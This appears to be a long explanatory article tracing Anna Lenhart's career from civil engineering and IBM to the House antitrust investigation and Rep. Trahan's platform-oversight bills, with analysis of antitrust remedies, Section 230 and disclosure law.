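# Anna Lenhart's career, from TechCongress fellow to policy fellow at George Washington University

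## Education and technical career before Congress

Anna Lenhart is an American technology policy researcher. She trained as a civil engineer, worked on AI ethics at IBM and spent three years as an aide in the US House of Representatives before moving to George Washington University in 2023. Much of her policy work concerns what online platforms should disclose, what they may do with people's data and who gets to check. She is a different person from Amanda Lenhart, who studies families and digital media.

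Her main posts, in order:

- About 2011–2016: software consultant and founder of an online career centre, San Diego
- 2016–2018: master's student in public policy, University of Michigan
- 2018–2019: consultant on federal government projects, IBM
- 2020: fellow with the House Judiciary antitrust subcommittee, through TechCongress, a programme that places mid-career technologists in Congress
- 2021 to early 2023: senior technology aide to Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts
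- From March 2023: policy fellow at George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics (IDDP), with an assignment as senior advisor at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

Her current position is uncertain because three undated biographies, each titled *Anna Lenhart*, describe it differently. Tech Policy Press's contributor page lists her as a policy fellow at George Washington University, while the Federation of American Scientists and the Knight First Amendment Institute call her an independent scholar whose most recent post was at the White House. Either description could be the newer one.

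The 116th Congress covered 2019–2020, the 117th 2021–2022 and the 118th 2023–2024. Every member of the House has a personal staff, who work on everything from constituents' worries to bills. Committees have their own staff, who specialise in the committee's subject and do most of the long investigations and detailed drafting. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, traces professional committee staff to a 1946 law under which committees were to hire experts on fitness alone, regardless of party. A 1970 law reserved a share of the posts for the minority party. Lenhart worked for a committee in 2020 and for a single member after that.

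An automated decision system is software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or which product a shopper sees first. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented check of the harm such a system may do, carried out before or during its use. For software that screens benefit claims, the assessors might record what data it uses, which claimants it tends to reject wrongly, and how they can appeal.

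### From biofuel to public policy

Lenhart earned her first degree, in civil engineering and public policy, at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Meet the Fellows 2020*, a short autobiography for TechCongress, she recalled "naively believing that technology would solve all the world's problems". She founded the campus chapter of Engineers for a Sustainable World and worked on projects that ranged from composting to making biodiesel in East Africa from jatropha, an oil-bearing shrub. She then went to Namibia on a Fulbright grant to study ways of turning waste into energy, according to TechCongress's biography *Anna Lenhart*, and spent a few years with biofuel start-ups there and in San Diego. She left the field disillusioned because she believed the political will to pay for sustainable systems was missing.

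For about five years in San Diego, Lenhart earned her living setting up Salesforce, a program for managing customer and donor records, for non-profits and businesses, and owned a consulting firm called Anani Cloud Solutions. During the same period she founded the Next Generation of Service, an online career centre for people considering a year of service work. On evenings and weekends she was live-in crisis support at a long-term recovery home, where she helped residents apply online for food assistance and jobs. She described watching them get automatic rejections, "presumably from an algorithm, with no explanation". She was guessing that an algorithm was responsible, so the episode isn't evidence that any particular system was unfair, but it helps to show why she later cared so much about explanations.

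In 2016 she moved to Ann Arbor for a master's at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, where she concentrated on economics and data science. One of her projects there modelled future job scenarios for the roughly 3.5 million truck drivers counted by the American Trucking Associations. She has described the model in only one sentence, which doesn't give its method or results.

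Counts of truck drivers above three million probably include delivery drivers and drivers who also sell goods, according to a study Land Line covered in *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*. Of the 3 million people in that category in 2016, only 1.7 million drove tractor-trailers. The study put the number of jobs at risk in the thousands. In *Automated vehicles will create a shift in workforce demands*, Shavers (2018) reported a similar conclusion from Michigan State University, that automation would displace a modest number of truck drivers, if any. The Trucker reported in *Autonomous trucks are here and ready to work. Is the industry ready?* that driverless trucks were hauling freight by November 2025. It is still unclear how many jobs they will displace.

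### The consensus conference

Lenhart's other graduate project was an event, for which she sought a library grant. In her pitch, *Washtenaw County Autonomous Vehicle Consensus Conference*, she complained that experts framed the campus discussions of self-driving cars and proposed one that local residents would frame instead.

A consensus conference is a Danish method from the mid-1980s. The organisers recruit 12 to 15 lay people, give them background reading, let them question experts in public and have them write a joint statement, usually over three days or more. In theory, lay people make good "value consultants" because they have a wider range of experience than specialists and are less subject to interest-group politics.

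*Consensus Conference on Autonomous Vehicles*, by Lenhart, Paki and Podolsky (2018), describes the conference they ran for $1,563, compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 that European conferences typically cost. Forty people applied, and the organisers picked 15 with the county's census figures in mind. Four dropped out, and the remaining 11 met on three Saturday mornings between February and April 2018.

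At the first meeting the panellists worked alone, then in groups of three or four, then all together, to list ten topics that excited or worried them about autonomous vehicles. Each panellist then placed five sticky dots beside the questions that most needed an expert. The organisers used these choices to look for speakers on safety and liability, policymaking, labour, inequality, and cyber security and privacy. The citizens framed the discussion in this way, and they also edited the questions, which Lenhart put to two expert panels on 24 March in front of about 40 people. Six days earlier a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first death of its kind. The death was the background to a Washington-style policy seminar on citizen deliberation, which CSPO announced for that April in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

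At the last meeting, the panel revised a draft the organisers had compiled from their notes and approved it line by line. In the statement, the panel called on officials to keep consulting the public, since the benefits would depend greatly on whether the vehicles were family cars, shared rides or mass transit. Two panellists accepted all the recommendations but would not wholeheartedly support going ahead with the technology. The final text therefore takes no position on speeding up or stopping fully automated ("Level 5") vehicles.

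The demonstration had mixed results. Attendance fell from 11 to 9 to 6, though a few absentees watched a recording or sent comments. Nine of the 11 panellists had college degrees, against a target of six, and seven already felt positive about autonomous vehicles, against a target of three. The organisers attributed some of these problems to low pay, as they offered $15 a meeting where $100 a day is usual. They approached more than 70 experts but found none willing to argue in public that the cyber risks were too great, although they had spoken to people who thought so. At the first meeting, all the panellists strongly agreed that their voice had been heard, but after the expert session more than half did not agree. Their confidence that a diverse group of citizens could agree on recommendations also fell slightly by the end.

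Local officials did, however, tell the organisers that almost everything they heard on this subject came from the car industry, and that they were open to some kind of citizens' commission. This supports Lenhart's complaint about who frames the issue, but it is much weaker evidence that a conference like this one changes policy. Only one news outlet picked up the press release.

### IBM and the limits of engineering

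After graduating in 2018, Lenhart joined IBM to see how a private company handles algorithms built with taxpayers' money. She told Justin Hendrix in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (2023) that she worked on automated decision systems at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Social Security Administration and the foreign aid agency USAID.

TechCongress and IDDP's staff biography, *Anna Lenhart*, describe her as a senior consultant and the AI Ethics Initiative Lead of IBM's federal consulting division. She described herself to Hendrix as a data scientist, and had written in 2020 that she joined as a public sector consultant. These descriptions are reasonably consistent, since they cover her rank, a special responsibility and her trade. The ethics title warrants caution because none of these accounts gives the size of the initiative or identifies a system it changed.

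IBM's research arm was already publishing on bias and explainability, and its design studio had written guidelines on AI ethics. Lenhart asked her managers whether the consultants could apply this work to their own machine-learning projects. They agreed, and she trained data scientists in it. Research on bias and explainability offers ways to measure whether a model's errors affect one group more than another, and to show which inputs influenced a particular decision and in which direction. On a benefits system, using both would let the agency see whom it was wrongly turning away and give rejected applicants the kind of explanation that the residents of the recovery home never got.

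Lenhart concluded that these tools have limits. In 2020 she wrote that some of the most pressing questions in AI ethics are beyond even the most well-intentioned engineers and need "thoughtful, nuanced, democratic discussion". Three years later she told Hendrix more bluntly that "we need some laws".

She did not say which questions she had in mind, but one could arise with software that flags benefit claims for investigation. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, of whom 200 in A and 100 in B are ineligible. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the ineligible claimants, and 80% of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 40 of A's 800 eligible claimants, or 5%, and 20 of B's 900, or about 2.2%. An eligible person in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to face a needless investigation. The engineers could equalize these rates by letting false flags in B rise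 to 45, but then only 64% of the flags in B would be correct. As long as the groups differ in how many people are ineligible and the software wrongly flags anyone, the engineers cannot make all three rates equal across the groups. They also cannot determine which kind of unfairness is worse by measuring more.

This doesn't mean the public should decide. Somebody has to notice the trade-off before anyone can debate it, and that takes training. Facts and values are also hard to separate. Whether to embrace driverless cars depends largely on how safe they are, and the Washtenaw panellists admitted that they still had questions about the technology when they wrote their statement. Specialists at a government agency have years to learn a subject and bosses who answer to elected officials, while eleven volunteers have three mornings and answer to nobody. A citizens' panel is also still framed from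 above, because someone has to choose the reading, find the speakers and draft the text. Three graduate students did this in Washtenaw County.

Most of this seems right. It is a good argument against underfunded panels and against asking lay people to settle matters of fact. It is weaker for a choice like the one between two kinds of false flag, where technical training gives no special authority. Specialists also have blind spots. Everyone on the conference's safety panel was optimistic about autonomous vehicles, and it was two of the citizens who put a doubt on the record. Lenhart's own position is milder than rule by citizens' panel. She wrote in 2020 that she wanted to spend her career connecting the values of non-experts with expert groups, which keeps experts involved. She also calls for laws, which leaves the decision with legislators.

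### Doctoral research at Maryland

By the time she reached Congress, Lenhart had also begun a doctorate at the University of Maryland, in its Ethics and Values in Design Lab. She told Hendrix in February 2023 that she had been working on it for four years, or since around 2019. She does not appear to have finished it, as the Federation of American Scientists and the Knight First Amendment Institute both call her a Ph.D. candidate in biographies written after her White House post.

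She studies public engagement in technology policy and the "social construction of expertise", roughly how some people come to count as experts and others don't. Her concern is the same one she had in Ann Arbor. She told Hendrix that policymakers consult specialists a great deal but don't always hear from constituents and users. One strand of her research examines how interested groups influence privacy policy in the United States and Europe. Two others directly involved members of the public.

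Lenhart, Gilbert and Shilton (2024) observe in *CONTENTR* that debates about regulating content moderation rarely involve the people it affects, and they offer an educational game in response. The lab developed the game in trials from May 2020 to June 2021, using an online whiteboard and a human facilitator, as the Ethics and Values in Design Lab explains in *CONTENTR*. Players run a start-up social media platform's trust and safety team, which sets the rules on content. In the first round they write the policy. In the second they apply it as moderators to cases drawn from real life. In the third they see the results of their decisions and add up two scores, one for free expression and one for community safety.

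The lab's deck, *Contentr, Content Moderation by Design* (2026), uses cards to introduce the law. Some bans are in place before play begins, including those on child sexual abuse material and advertising for sex trafficking. Another card covers Section 230, the 1996 provision that largely shields online services from liability for what their users post. Under that card, the platform may moderate and is not liable. Players therefore learn that the company has to make many of the hard decisions.

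The designers chose the two values that the game scores, so they are doing some framing of their own. The lab does warn players not to treat the game as a comprehensive picture of trust and safety work. The game is also far easier to repeat than a consensus conference. The 2026 edition comes with slides and a *CONTENTR Teacher Guide* (2026), which recommends teams of three, and the lab offers a template for classes that want to write new cards.

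The other study was about smart homes. For *Nobody's Happy*, Park, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), including Lenhart, ran focus groups with 32 privacy-conscious "power users" who had put significant time, money and technical skill into their smart homes. The title comes from a participant who found the technology too basic for IT enthusiasts and too complex for everyone else. The paper proposes design changes, chiefly to give users a clearer view of what their devices collect and more control over it, but also concludes that technologies that gather a lot of user data need greater regulation. *You Shouldn't Need to Share Your Data* (Lenhart, Park and colleagues, 2023) examines the risks such users perceive and what they do to reduce them.

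The study's 32 participants were chosen for their concern about privacy, so they don't represent the public, and it isn't very surprising if they favour more regulation. The study is more useful as a test of whether people can protect their own privacy. If people with this much skill and patience still want a better view of their own data, telling ordinary households to look after their own privacy is a weak policy.

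## The TechCongress fellowship and the House antitrust investigation, 2020

Lenhart came to Congress through a fellowship from TechCongress, a non-profit whose founder predicted in 2015 that technology would touch virtually every issue before Congress by 2020. She worked for about a year, until around 6 January 2021, with the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, chaired by David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat. About a month later she joined Representative Lori Trahan's office as regular staff, so accounts that place the fellowship there are wrong.

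### How TechCongress works

TechCongress chose Lenhart as one of six fellows from 308 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2019). The others included a former Navy special warfare officer and a security researcher from Cisco. In its advertisement for her year, *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2019), TechCongress asked for at least four years of work or postgraduate study, some technical training and an ability to explain technology to non-experts. Applicants did not need government experience.

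TechCongress now runs separate tracks for early-career and mid-career applicants, and the mid-career track requires eight years' experience. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, candidates submit two essays and a policy memo, which selectors first read without names attached. Two rounds of interviews follow. Fellows then spend three weeks learning how Congress works and about three more meeting offices that might take them. TechCongress makes introductions, but fellows largely find their own placements.

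A fellow reports to a senior aide and does much the same work as other staff, such as researching policy, briefing members, drafting bills and preparing hearings or investigations. TechCongress pays the stipend, but fellows must follow House and Senate ethics rules and sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. TechCongress warns applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, and it judges them more by what they learn, which seems a fair standard for Lenhart's year too.

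In January 2026, Lenhart and Dylan Irlbeck, another former fellow, helped train that year's 16 fellows by speaking to them about a staffer's daily work and the structure of oversight hearings (TechCongress, 2026).

### The investigation of the four companies

The Judiciary Committee opened its investigation in June 2019, about six months before Lenhart's fellowship began. The committee aimed to document competition problems in digital markets, examine whether dominant companies were behaving anti-competitively, and decide whether existing laws and enforcement were good enough. Staff collected nearly 1.3 million documents from the companies and others, and interviewed more than 240 people.

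Lenhart told Hendrix that she spent much of her time on cloud computing, which interested her because AI and smart homes depend on it. She also looked at web browsers and documents about how dominant companies use their rivals' data. A company that runs a marketplace can see what other firms sell there and use that information to design a competing product. Because of the pandemic, she did much of this reading at home, late at night.

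On 29 July 2020 Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Tim Cook of Apple, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Sundar Pichai of Google testified together by video. Members questioned them about topics including Facebook's purchase of Instagram, Apple's control of its App Store and Google's treatment of other websites. Bezos said Amazon had a policy against using data about individual sellers to help its own brands, but that he couldn't guarantee nobody had ever broken it.

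The subcommittee's Democratic staff published their report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*, on 6 October 2020. It runs to about 450 pages and covers ten markets, including cloud computing and browsers. The staff concluded that each company had become a gatekeeper over a key channel of distribution and was using that position to protect and extend its power. Their main recommendations were:

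- Structural separation, which would stop a dominant platform from owning certain businesses that compete with the firms depending on it
- A non-discrimination rule, which would stop a platform from favouring its own products
- Interoperability and data portability, so that users could switch services without losing their contacts or data
- A presumption against further acquisitions by dominant platforms, unless the companies could show that a deal served the public interest
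- Stronger antitrust laws and more money for the agencies that enforce them

Lenhart calls the investigation bipartisan, which fairly describes the inquiry, but the parties disagreed over remedies. Ken Buck, a senior Republican on the subcommittee, agreed with much of what the investigation found but rejected structural separation.

It isn't clear how much of the report is Lenhart's work. TechCongress says that fellows helped draft it but doesn't name them. Lenhart has described the subjects she worked on but has not claimed any particular finding or recommendation.

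### From algorithms to competition

Lenhart had expected to spend the year on automated decision systems, algorithmic impact assessments and data rights, a continuation of her work at IBM. She changed her plans after meeting Cicilline's team because, she told Hendrix, much of the conduct they were examining was happening "at the hands of automated decision systems". Her examples were Amazon's buy box, the default shopping settings on its Alexa voice assistant, Google's advertising exchange and the order of apps in Apple's App Store.

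The buy box is the part of an Amazon product page with the button for adding an item to the basket. Several sellers, sometimes including Amazon, may offer the same item, and software selects which offer the button adds. Shoppers can look for the other offers, but many don't.

Suppose an independent seller offers a kettle for $20 and Amazon offers the same kettle for $21, with equally fast delivery. Amazon collects $3 in fees if the independent makes the sale and earns $5 if it sells its own kettle. Software that compared only price and delivery would feature the $20 kettle. Now suppose the software subtracts $2 from Amazon's price before comparing the offers. Amazon's kettle counts as $19 and gets the button. Each shopper who clicks it pays a dollar more than necessary, Amazon earns two dollars more, and the independent loses a sale.

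Nobody at Amazon has to decide anything about that particular kettle, and neither the shopper nor the seller can see the adjustment. They are in a similar position to someone who is automatically refused food assistance without explanation. But a benefits agency gains nothing by mistakenly turning away eligible people and might well fix its software once an assessment showed the error, while a company that profits from the adjustment has a reason to keep it. This is a good reason to treat the problem as one of competition as well as software design.

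The argument also requires evidence that the company is dominant, because shoppers with good alternatives would eventually leave a shop that kept steering them to worse offers. And it requires evidence that the offers are comparable. If Amazon's kettles arrive sooner or break less often, Amazon may deserve to win the button most of the time, so counting how often it wins is not enough by itself.

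### The argument over break-ups

Lenhart's case for breaking up some companies starts with the United States letting Google buy DoubleClick and YouTube, and letting Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. She admires European antitrust investigations but thinks European officials are limited in what they can do about American companies, so the United States has to carry out any structural separation. She told Hendrix that the companies are too big and "probably need to be split up in a strategic way", in the markets where separation is needed.

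She also makes the political argument that very large companies can ignore the people meant to regulate them. She remembers Bezos at the July hearing, leaning back and eating grapes as if nobody could touch him. She admits that she doesn't know what he was thinking, so the story is mainly evidence of how the hearing affected her. Her more serious worry is that a government may find it awkward to punish a company it depends on for basic services. She believes that Amazon's cloud division hosts most government websites.

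In the kettle example, a break-up could also raise prices. If the law barred Amazon from selling kettles on its own marketplace, the independent would have one fewer competitor and might raise its price to $23. If the law instead barred only the hidden $2 adjustment, shoppers would get the $20 kettle, and Amazon's $21 offer would still limit what the independent could charge. Supermarkets' own brands keep other brands' prices down in much the same way. On these facts, the non-discrimination rule is better for shoppers than separation, if somebody can enforce it.

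The two sides disagree mainly about enforcement. A company that loses one hidden advantage can look for another, such as giving extra weight to deliveries from its own warehouses, and it will usually have a respectable reason for the change. Justice Department lawyers made this point about Google, warning that if it kept all of its advertising technology, it could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

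That case is the closest test so far of Lenhart's argument, because it concerns the same ad exchange she mentioned to Hendrix. The exchange auctions advertising space on web pages, and Google also owns the leading software that publishers use to sell that space. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had built an illegal monopoly, partly by tying the exchange to the software. But in September 2026 she refused to make Google sell either one, calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

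*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes and criticizes Judge Brinkema's reasons for rejecting a break-up. She thought it would be too complex, and that sharing data and opening Google's systems to rivals would achieve the same thing. She accepted Google's argument that divestiture isn't the remedy for unlawful tying. Her other reasons were that the government had no committed buyer and that AI might soon upset the market. Google had also stressed the risk of disruption, telling the court that the technology behind the exchange handles 55 million requests a second.

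Google must let rival exchanges connect to its publisher software on the same terms as Google's own exchange, and it may not use its main ad-buying tool to steer bids to that exchange unless doing so serves the advertiser's goals. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee these requirements for six years, rather than the fifteen the government wanted.

The objection about disruption is serious because websites depend on this advertising. The judge's confidence in conduct rules is less convincing. Montoya writes that the government showed Google repeatedly inventing new tactics after dropping old ones, and that the judge played this evidence down. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that European regulators looked at the same conduct and concluded that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. Lenhart's case for separation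 will look much stronger if the monitor keeps finding new forms of favouritism, but if the rules hold, there will be little reason to accept the disruption of a break-up.

### What became of the bills

In June 2021 House members turned the main recommendations into a package of bills. One would have banned self-preferencing by the largest platforms, and another would have let regulators force them to sell businesses that created a conflict of interest. Others dealt with acquisitions, data portability and the fees companies pay when they notify the government of a merger. The Judiciary Committee approved them all that month, but the House never voted on the four that would have restricted the platforms directly. A Senate version of the self-preferencing ban passed committee in January 2022 but also never reached a floor vote.

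Two modest measures did become law in a December 2022 spending act. They raised filing fees for the largest mergers and made it easier for state attorneys general to keep antitrust cases in the courts where they had filed them.

When members introduced the package, Lenhart was already working for Trahan, who did not sit on the Judiciary Committee. No available account credits Lenhart with drafting any of these bills. She told Hendrix that she had got her hopes up and they were "a little bit smashed". She still thought the campaign had changed how people talk about technology companies, which is plausible but hard to measure.

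### The federal cases in late 2026

The enforcement agencies have gone further than Congress, though none of their cases has produced a break-up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts their record in trying to break up large technology companies at 0–3. Lina Khan, a lawyer on the House investigation, was chairing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when it sued Amazon. But the agencies made their own inquiries, and the lawsuits can't simply be attributed to the House report, let alone to one fellow.

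Courts have twice found that Google broke the law but have twice declined to make it sell anything. In the case over its search engine, a judge refused in September 2025 to order the sale of its Chrome browser, and both sides have appealed. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the monopoly finding thrown out. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, as Law360 reports in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google is also appealing in the second case, over advertising, and the Justice Department has left open the possibility of appealing too.

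The FTC sued Facebook, now called Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 because he found that it does not currently have a monopoly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC is asking an appeals court to revive the case. Meta responds that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Its services now look more like TikTok and YouTube, so it faces more competitors. This complicates Lenhart's argument about past mergers. Even if approving the Instagram deal was a mistake, the market may have changed too much for a court to undo it, which makes the House staff's proposal to block such deals at the start look more useful.

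The FTC's case against Amazon also centers on the buy box, but its complaint differs from Lenhart's. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) explains the FTC's allegation that Amazon takes the button away from sellers whose products it finds at a lower price on another site. If the independent seller in the example sold its kettle for $18 on its own website, it could lose the button on Amazon, so it has a reason to charge more everywhere. The FTC and the states suing with it estimate the cost to American shoppers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon maintains that its pricing rules protect customers' trust. The non-jury trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports sellers' complaints that Amazon's fees and policies have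 got worse since the FTC sued in 2023.

The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that it illegally protects the iPhone from competition. The case may never go to trial. Apple has made several offers to settle, and the two sides were in early talks in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026). They were still fighting over documents in October, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026).

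## Work for Representative Lori Trahan on platform oversight, 2021–2023

Lenhart was finishing her fellowship when rioters broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021. That morning she was working from home on 16th Street in Washington and could hear people on their way to the rally near the White House. She was cheerful because Democrats had just won the Georgia races that would give them control of the Senate. Hours later she was waiting to hear whether colleagues in the Capitol were safe.

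She told Hendrix that she had just spent a year studying the advertising market and the incentives of online platforms, and that their role in the attack seemed obvious to her. She decided she had to stay in Congress and approached Trahan's office. When she started there, a fence and National Guard troops surrounded the Capitol. But outsiders had little way to measure how much the platforms had contributed to the riot, since only the companies knew which posts their software had recommended to whom. Much of her work for Trahan was an attempt to give outsiders access to that kind of data.

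### A technology agenda from scratch

Trahan had a background in advertising technology and was new to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles online safety and privacy. She had no established technology agenda, so Lenhart, her senior legislative aide and technology policy advisor, could build one.

Like fellows, an aide in this position does research, briefing and drafting, but she also suggests which problems the member should take up and looks for cosponsors and outside groups to support the member's bills. Most aides cover so many subjects that they may not have time to check a lobbyist's warning that a clause will hurt someone. Lenhart had time to check such claims about technology, and she said that neither Cicilline nor Trahan consulted company lobbyists about their proposals.

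Lenhart has said she worked on two of Trahan's bills, the Social Media DATA Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act (DSOSA). The office's other technology bills included the TLDR Act, which would have required short summaries of terms of service, and the FTC Whistleblower Act, which Trahan sponsored with Jan Schakowsky of Illinois. Lenhart describes these two in *Federal AI Legislation* (2023) but does not say she worked on either.

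### Section 230, and liability versus process

A restaurant can sue a diner who posts a false and damaging review, but Section 230 prevents it from suing the review site. The law also protects sites that remove material they consider objectionable, even if it is legal. When Lenhart arrived in Congress, members of both parties had written dozens of bills to change the law.

Many of those bills would have made platforms liable for more of what they carry. Lanier and Stanger argue in *Sunset and Renew Section 230 Should Protect Human Speech Not Algorithmic Virality* that algorithmic amplification is a product, and that companies should answer for the demonstrable harm it does. Social media companies now choose which posts to show each person, usually the ones that will keep that person looking. If a company sells car seats that it knows are faulty, injured customers can sue. Liability of this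 kind compensates the victims and puts the cost on the company best placed to prevent the harm. It also doesn't depend on Congress setting up a competent regulator.

A recent settlement has strengthened this case. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 48 states and promised to change its policies and settings to protect children, according to *Fears About Kids' Online Safety Unite Democrats and Republicans* (Tahir, 2026). The settlement doesn't establish how far Section 230 protects a company's design choices, but Meta did agree to change some of its own.

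A company that can be sued over individual posts has a financial incentive to delete legal ones. For example, a site might receive 1,000 defamation complaints, of which 100 are justified. Each post earns the site a fraction of a cent, while investigating a complaint might cost $20 and losing a lawsuit might cost thousands. The cheapest policy is to delete all 1,000 posts, including the 900 that are legal. Liability would also do little about most false claims about vaccines or the climate, because they are legal and nobody could win a lawsuit over them even without Section 230. At a Senate hearing on the law's thirtieth anniversary, several witnesses suggested that keeping it might be the least bad option for free speech, according to IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*.

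Lenhart instead wanted Congress to regulate the process of content moderation, treating it as a system of algorithms, people and design choices, and to give companies reasons to run that system better. By "better" she meant that companies should write policies based on stated values, apply them competently, think about the risks their services pose to society and plan how to reduce them. "I don't mean take down more stuff or leave more stuff up", she told Hendrix. This approach can deal with harmful but legal material without requiring officials to rule on particular posts. In its *Fact Sheet* on DSOSA, Trahan's office compared the approach to existing safety oversight of banks and healthcare.

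Process rules let a company produce excellent paperwork while changing very little, and they provide no money to someone it has harmed. They still seem the better starting point for legal but harmful content. Liability is stronger for a design that a company knows is hurting people. The two can also work together, since a family suing a platform would benefit from seeing its risk assessments, although a company that expects its assessments to be used in court will write them more guardedly.

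### The Social Media DATA Act

Trahan's work on platform oversight began with advertising. She was promoting the Social Media DATA Act by May 2021, when she discussed it in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want advertising transparency from Big Tech* (2021). The bill would have given academic researchers and the FTC more access to information about targeted advertisements, which are hard to scrutinise because people outside the chosen audience may never see them.

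When Lenhart asked public interest groups for help with the bill, many had never considered whether researchers should get platform data, or how to reconcile that with privacy and the Constitution. This changed quickly. After Facebook's internal research on the harm its products caused became public in 2021, the Stanford law professor Nate Persily gave a Senate committee a draft law on researcher access. His draft led to a Senate bill, as the Belfer Center's *Congress and Researcher Access to Social Media Data* recounts.

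### What DSOSA would have required

Trahan introduced DSOSA in February 2022 and included language similar to the earlier bill's advertising provisions. Her office's *Section-by-Section* sets out duties that grow with the size of the platform. For example, a very large video service whose software has started recommending extreme dieting videos to teenagers would have more duties than a smaller service with the same problem.

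The service would first have to report on its "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content, discrimination, and malfunctions or manipulation that could foreseeably harm public health, minors, elections or civic discourse. The dieting videos would probably count as a risk to both public health and minors.

The platform would also have to report what it was doing about those risks, such as adjusting its recommendation software, testing new features for harm before releasing them, or hiring more moderators. The bill's list of possible measures includes citizen panels to help make moderation rules. Lenhart hasn't claimed credit for that idea, though the conference she ran in Michigan suggests she may have contributed to it.

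Each year, independent auditors would judge whether the service had fully described its known risks, used adequate methods to find risks, and carried out the measures it reported. False or misleading reports would be illegal under a rule that Trahan's office modelled on securities law.

These duties could have let a platform do little to reduce its risks. The office's own summary describes a duty to report mitigation measures, although Lenhart later wrote that large platforms would need to mitigate their risks as well as assess them. The FTC's guidance on best practice would not have been binding, so the video service could have chosen a weak measure, carried it out faithfully and satisfied the auditors on that point. The auditors could have recommended something better, and the FTC would have published a yearly assessment of how well the large platforms were reducing risks, but the bill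 relied heavily on embarrassment to make platforms act on these findings.

Researchers could supply some of that. Those at approved universities and non-profits could apply for certification, and the FTC would decide what data they could see and under what security. They might learn how many teenagers had watched the dieting videos, and how many had searched for them rather than seen them recommended. The service would have to strip identities from private information and withhold precise locations, and people with private profiles could opt out. The bill would also have protected researchers who set up test accounts, such as one posing as a 14-year-old, even if a platform's terms forbade it.

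Researchers would get a library containing each advertisement, who paid for it and how much, whom the advertiser tried to reach, and who actually saw it. The intended and actual audiences can differ, which a record of the advertiser's choices alone would not show. For example, an employer may aim a job advertisement at all adults, but the platform's software may show it mostly to men because men click on it more.

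Users would be able to appeal when a platform removed their posts. The FTC could also require large platforms to offer a feed that didn't use personal data to rank content.

### The new bureau

The FTC would run all this through a new bureau with at least 500 staff, including 80 technologists and 15 constitutional lawyers (Hendrix, *Reps. Trahan, Schiff & Casten Introduce Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act*, 2022). The bill authorised $500 million a year, more than the FTC's entire budget at the time. All four of its cosponsors were Democrats (ProPublica, *H.R.6796*, 2022).

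Lenhart told Hendrix that many Republicans wanted to know more about how platforms make decisions, but disliked paying for a new agency or bureau to find out. Another reason to hesitate is that a bureau that reviews how platforms affect "civic discourse" could pressure them to suppress legal opinions, and its leaders would change with the president. Bakich (2025) found in *Gus Bilirakis Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* that some Republicans remain wary of giving the federal government more power, even to protect children online.

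She replied that such a system can't run without some capacity in government, because somebody has to write the disclosure rules, read what the companies submit, protect users' privacy and decide who counts as a qualified researcher. This is a convincing case for a regulator, but not for one of this size, and it doesn't address political interference. The bill did include some protection, since the guidance was to aim for neutrality about content, but that would help less if a president controlled the FTC closely. In December 2025, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2025) called on Congress to preserve and strengthen the agency's independence.

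### The First Amendment case against disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In 2022, California passed a law requiring large social media companies to report how their policies treat hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other contested subjects. X sued, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak on controversial matters. The trial court refused to block the law because the Supreme Court had upheld disclosure requirements for advertisers, according to FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

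The Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with X in 2024. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had urged it to do so, warning that a win for California would endanger the press's editorial independence. If a state can make a platform explain what it regards as misinformation, it might also make a newspaper explain which letters it refuses to print. An official who dislikes the answer can then apply pressure without ordering anyone to remove anything.

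In August 2026, John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, reached the opposite result. He dismissed X's challenge to a similar state law, ruling that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" to it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). He reasoned that the law only requires companies to speak truthfully about what they offer. A company describing its own service is engaged in commercial speech even if the subject is controversial, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026) notes. Other courts don't have to follow Cronan's decision because it came from a trial court.

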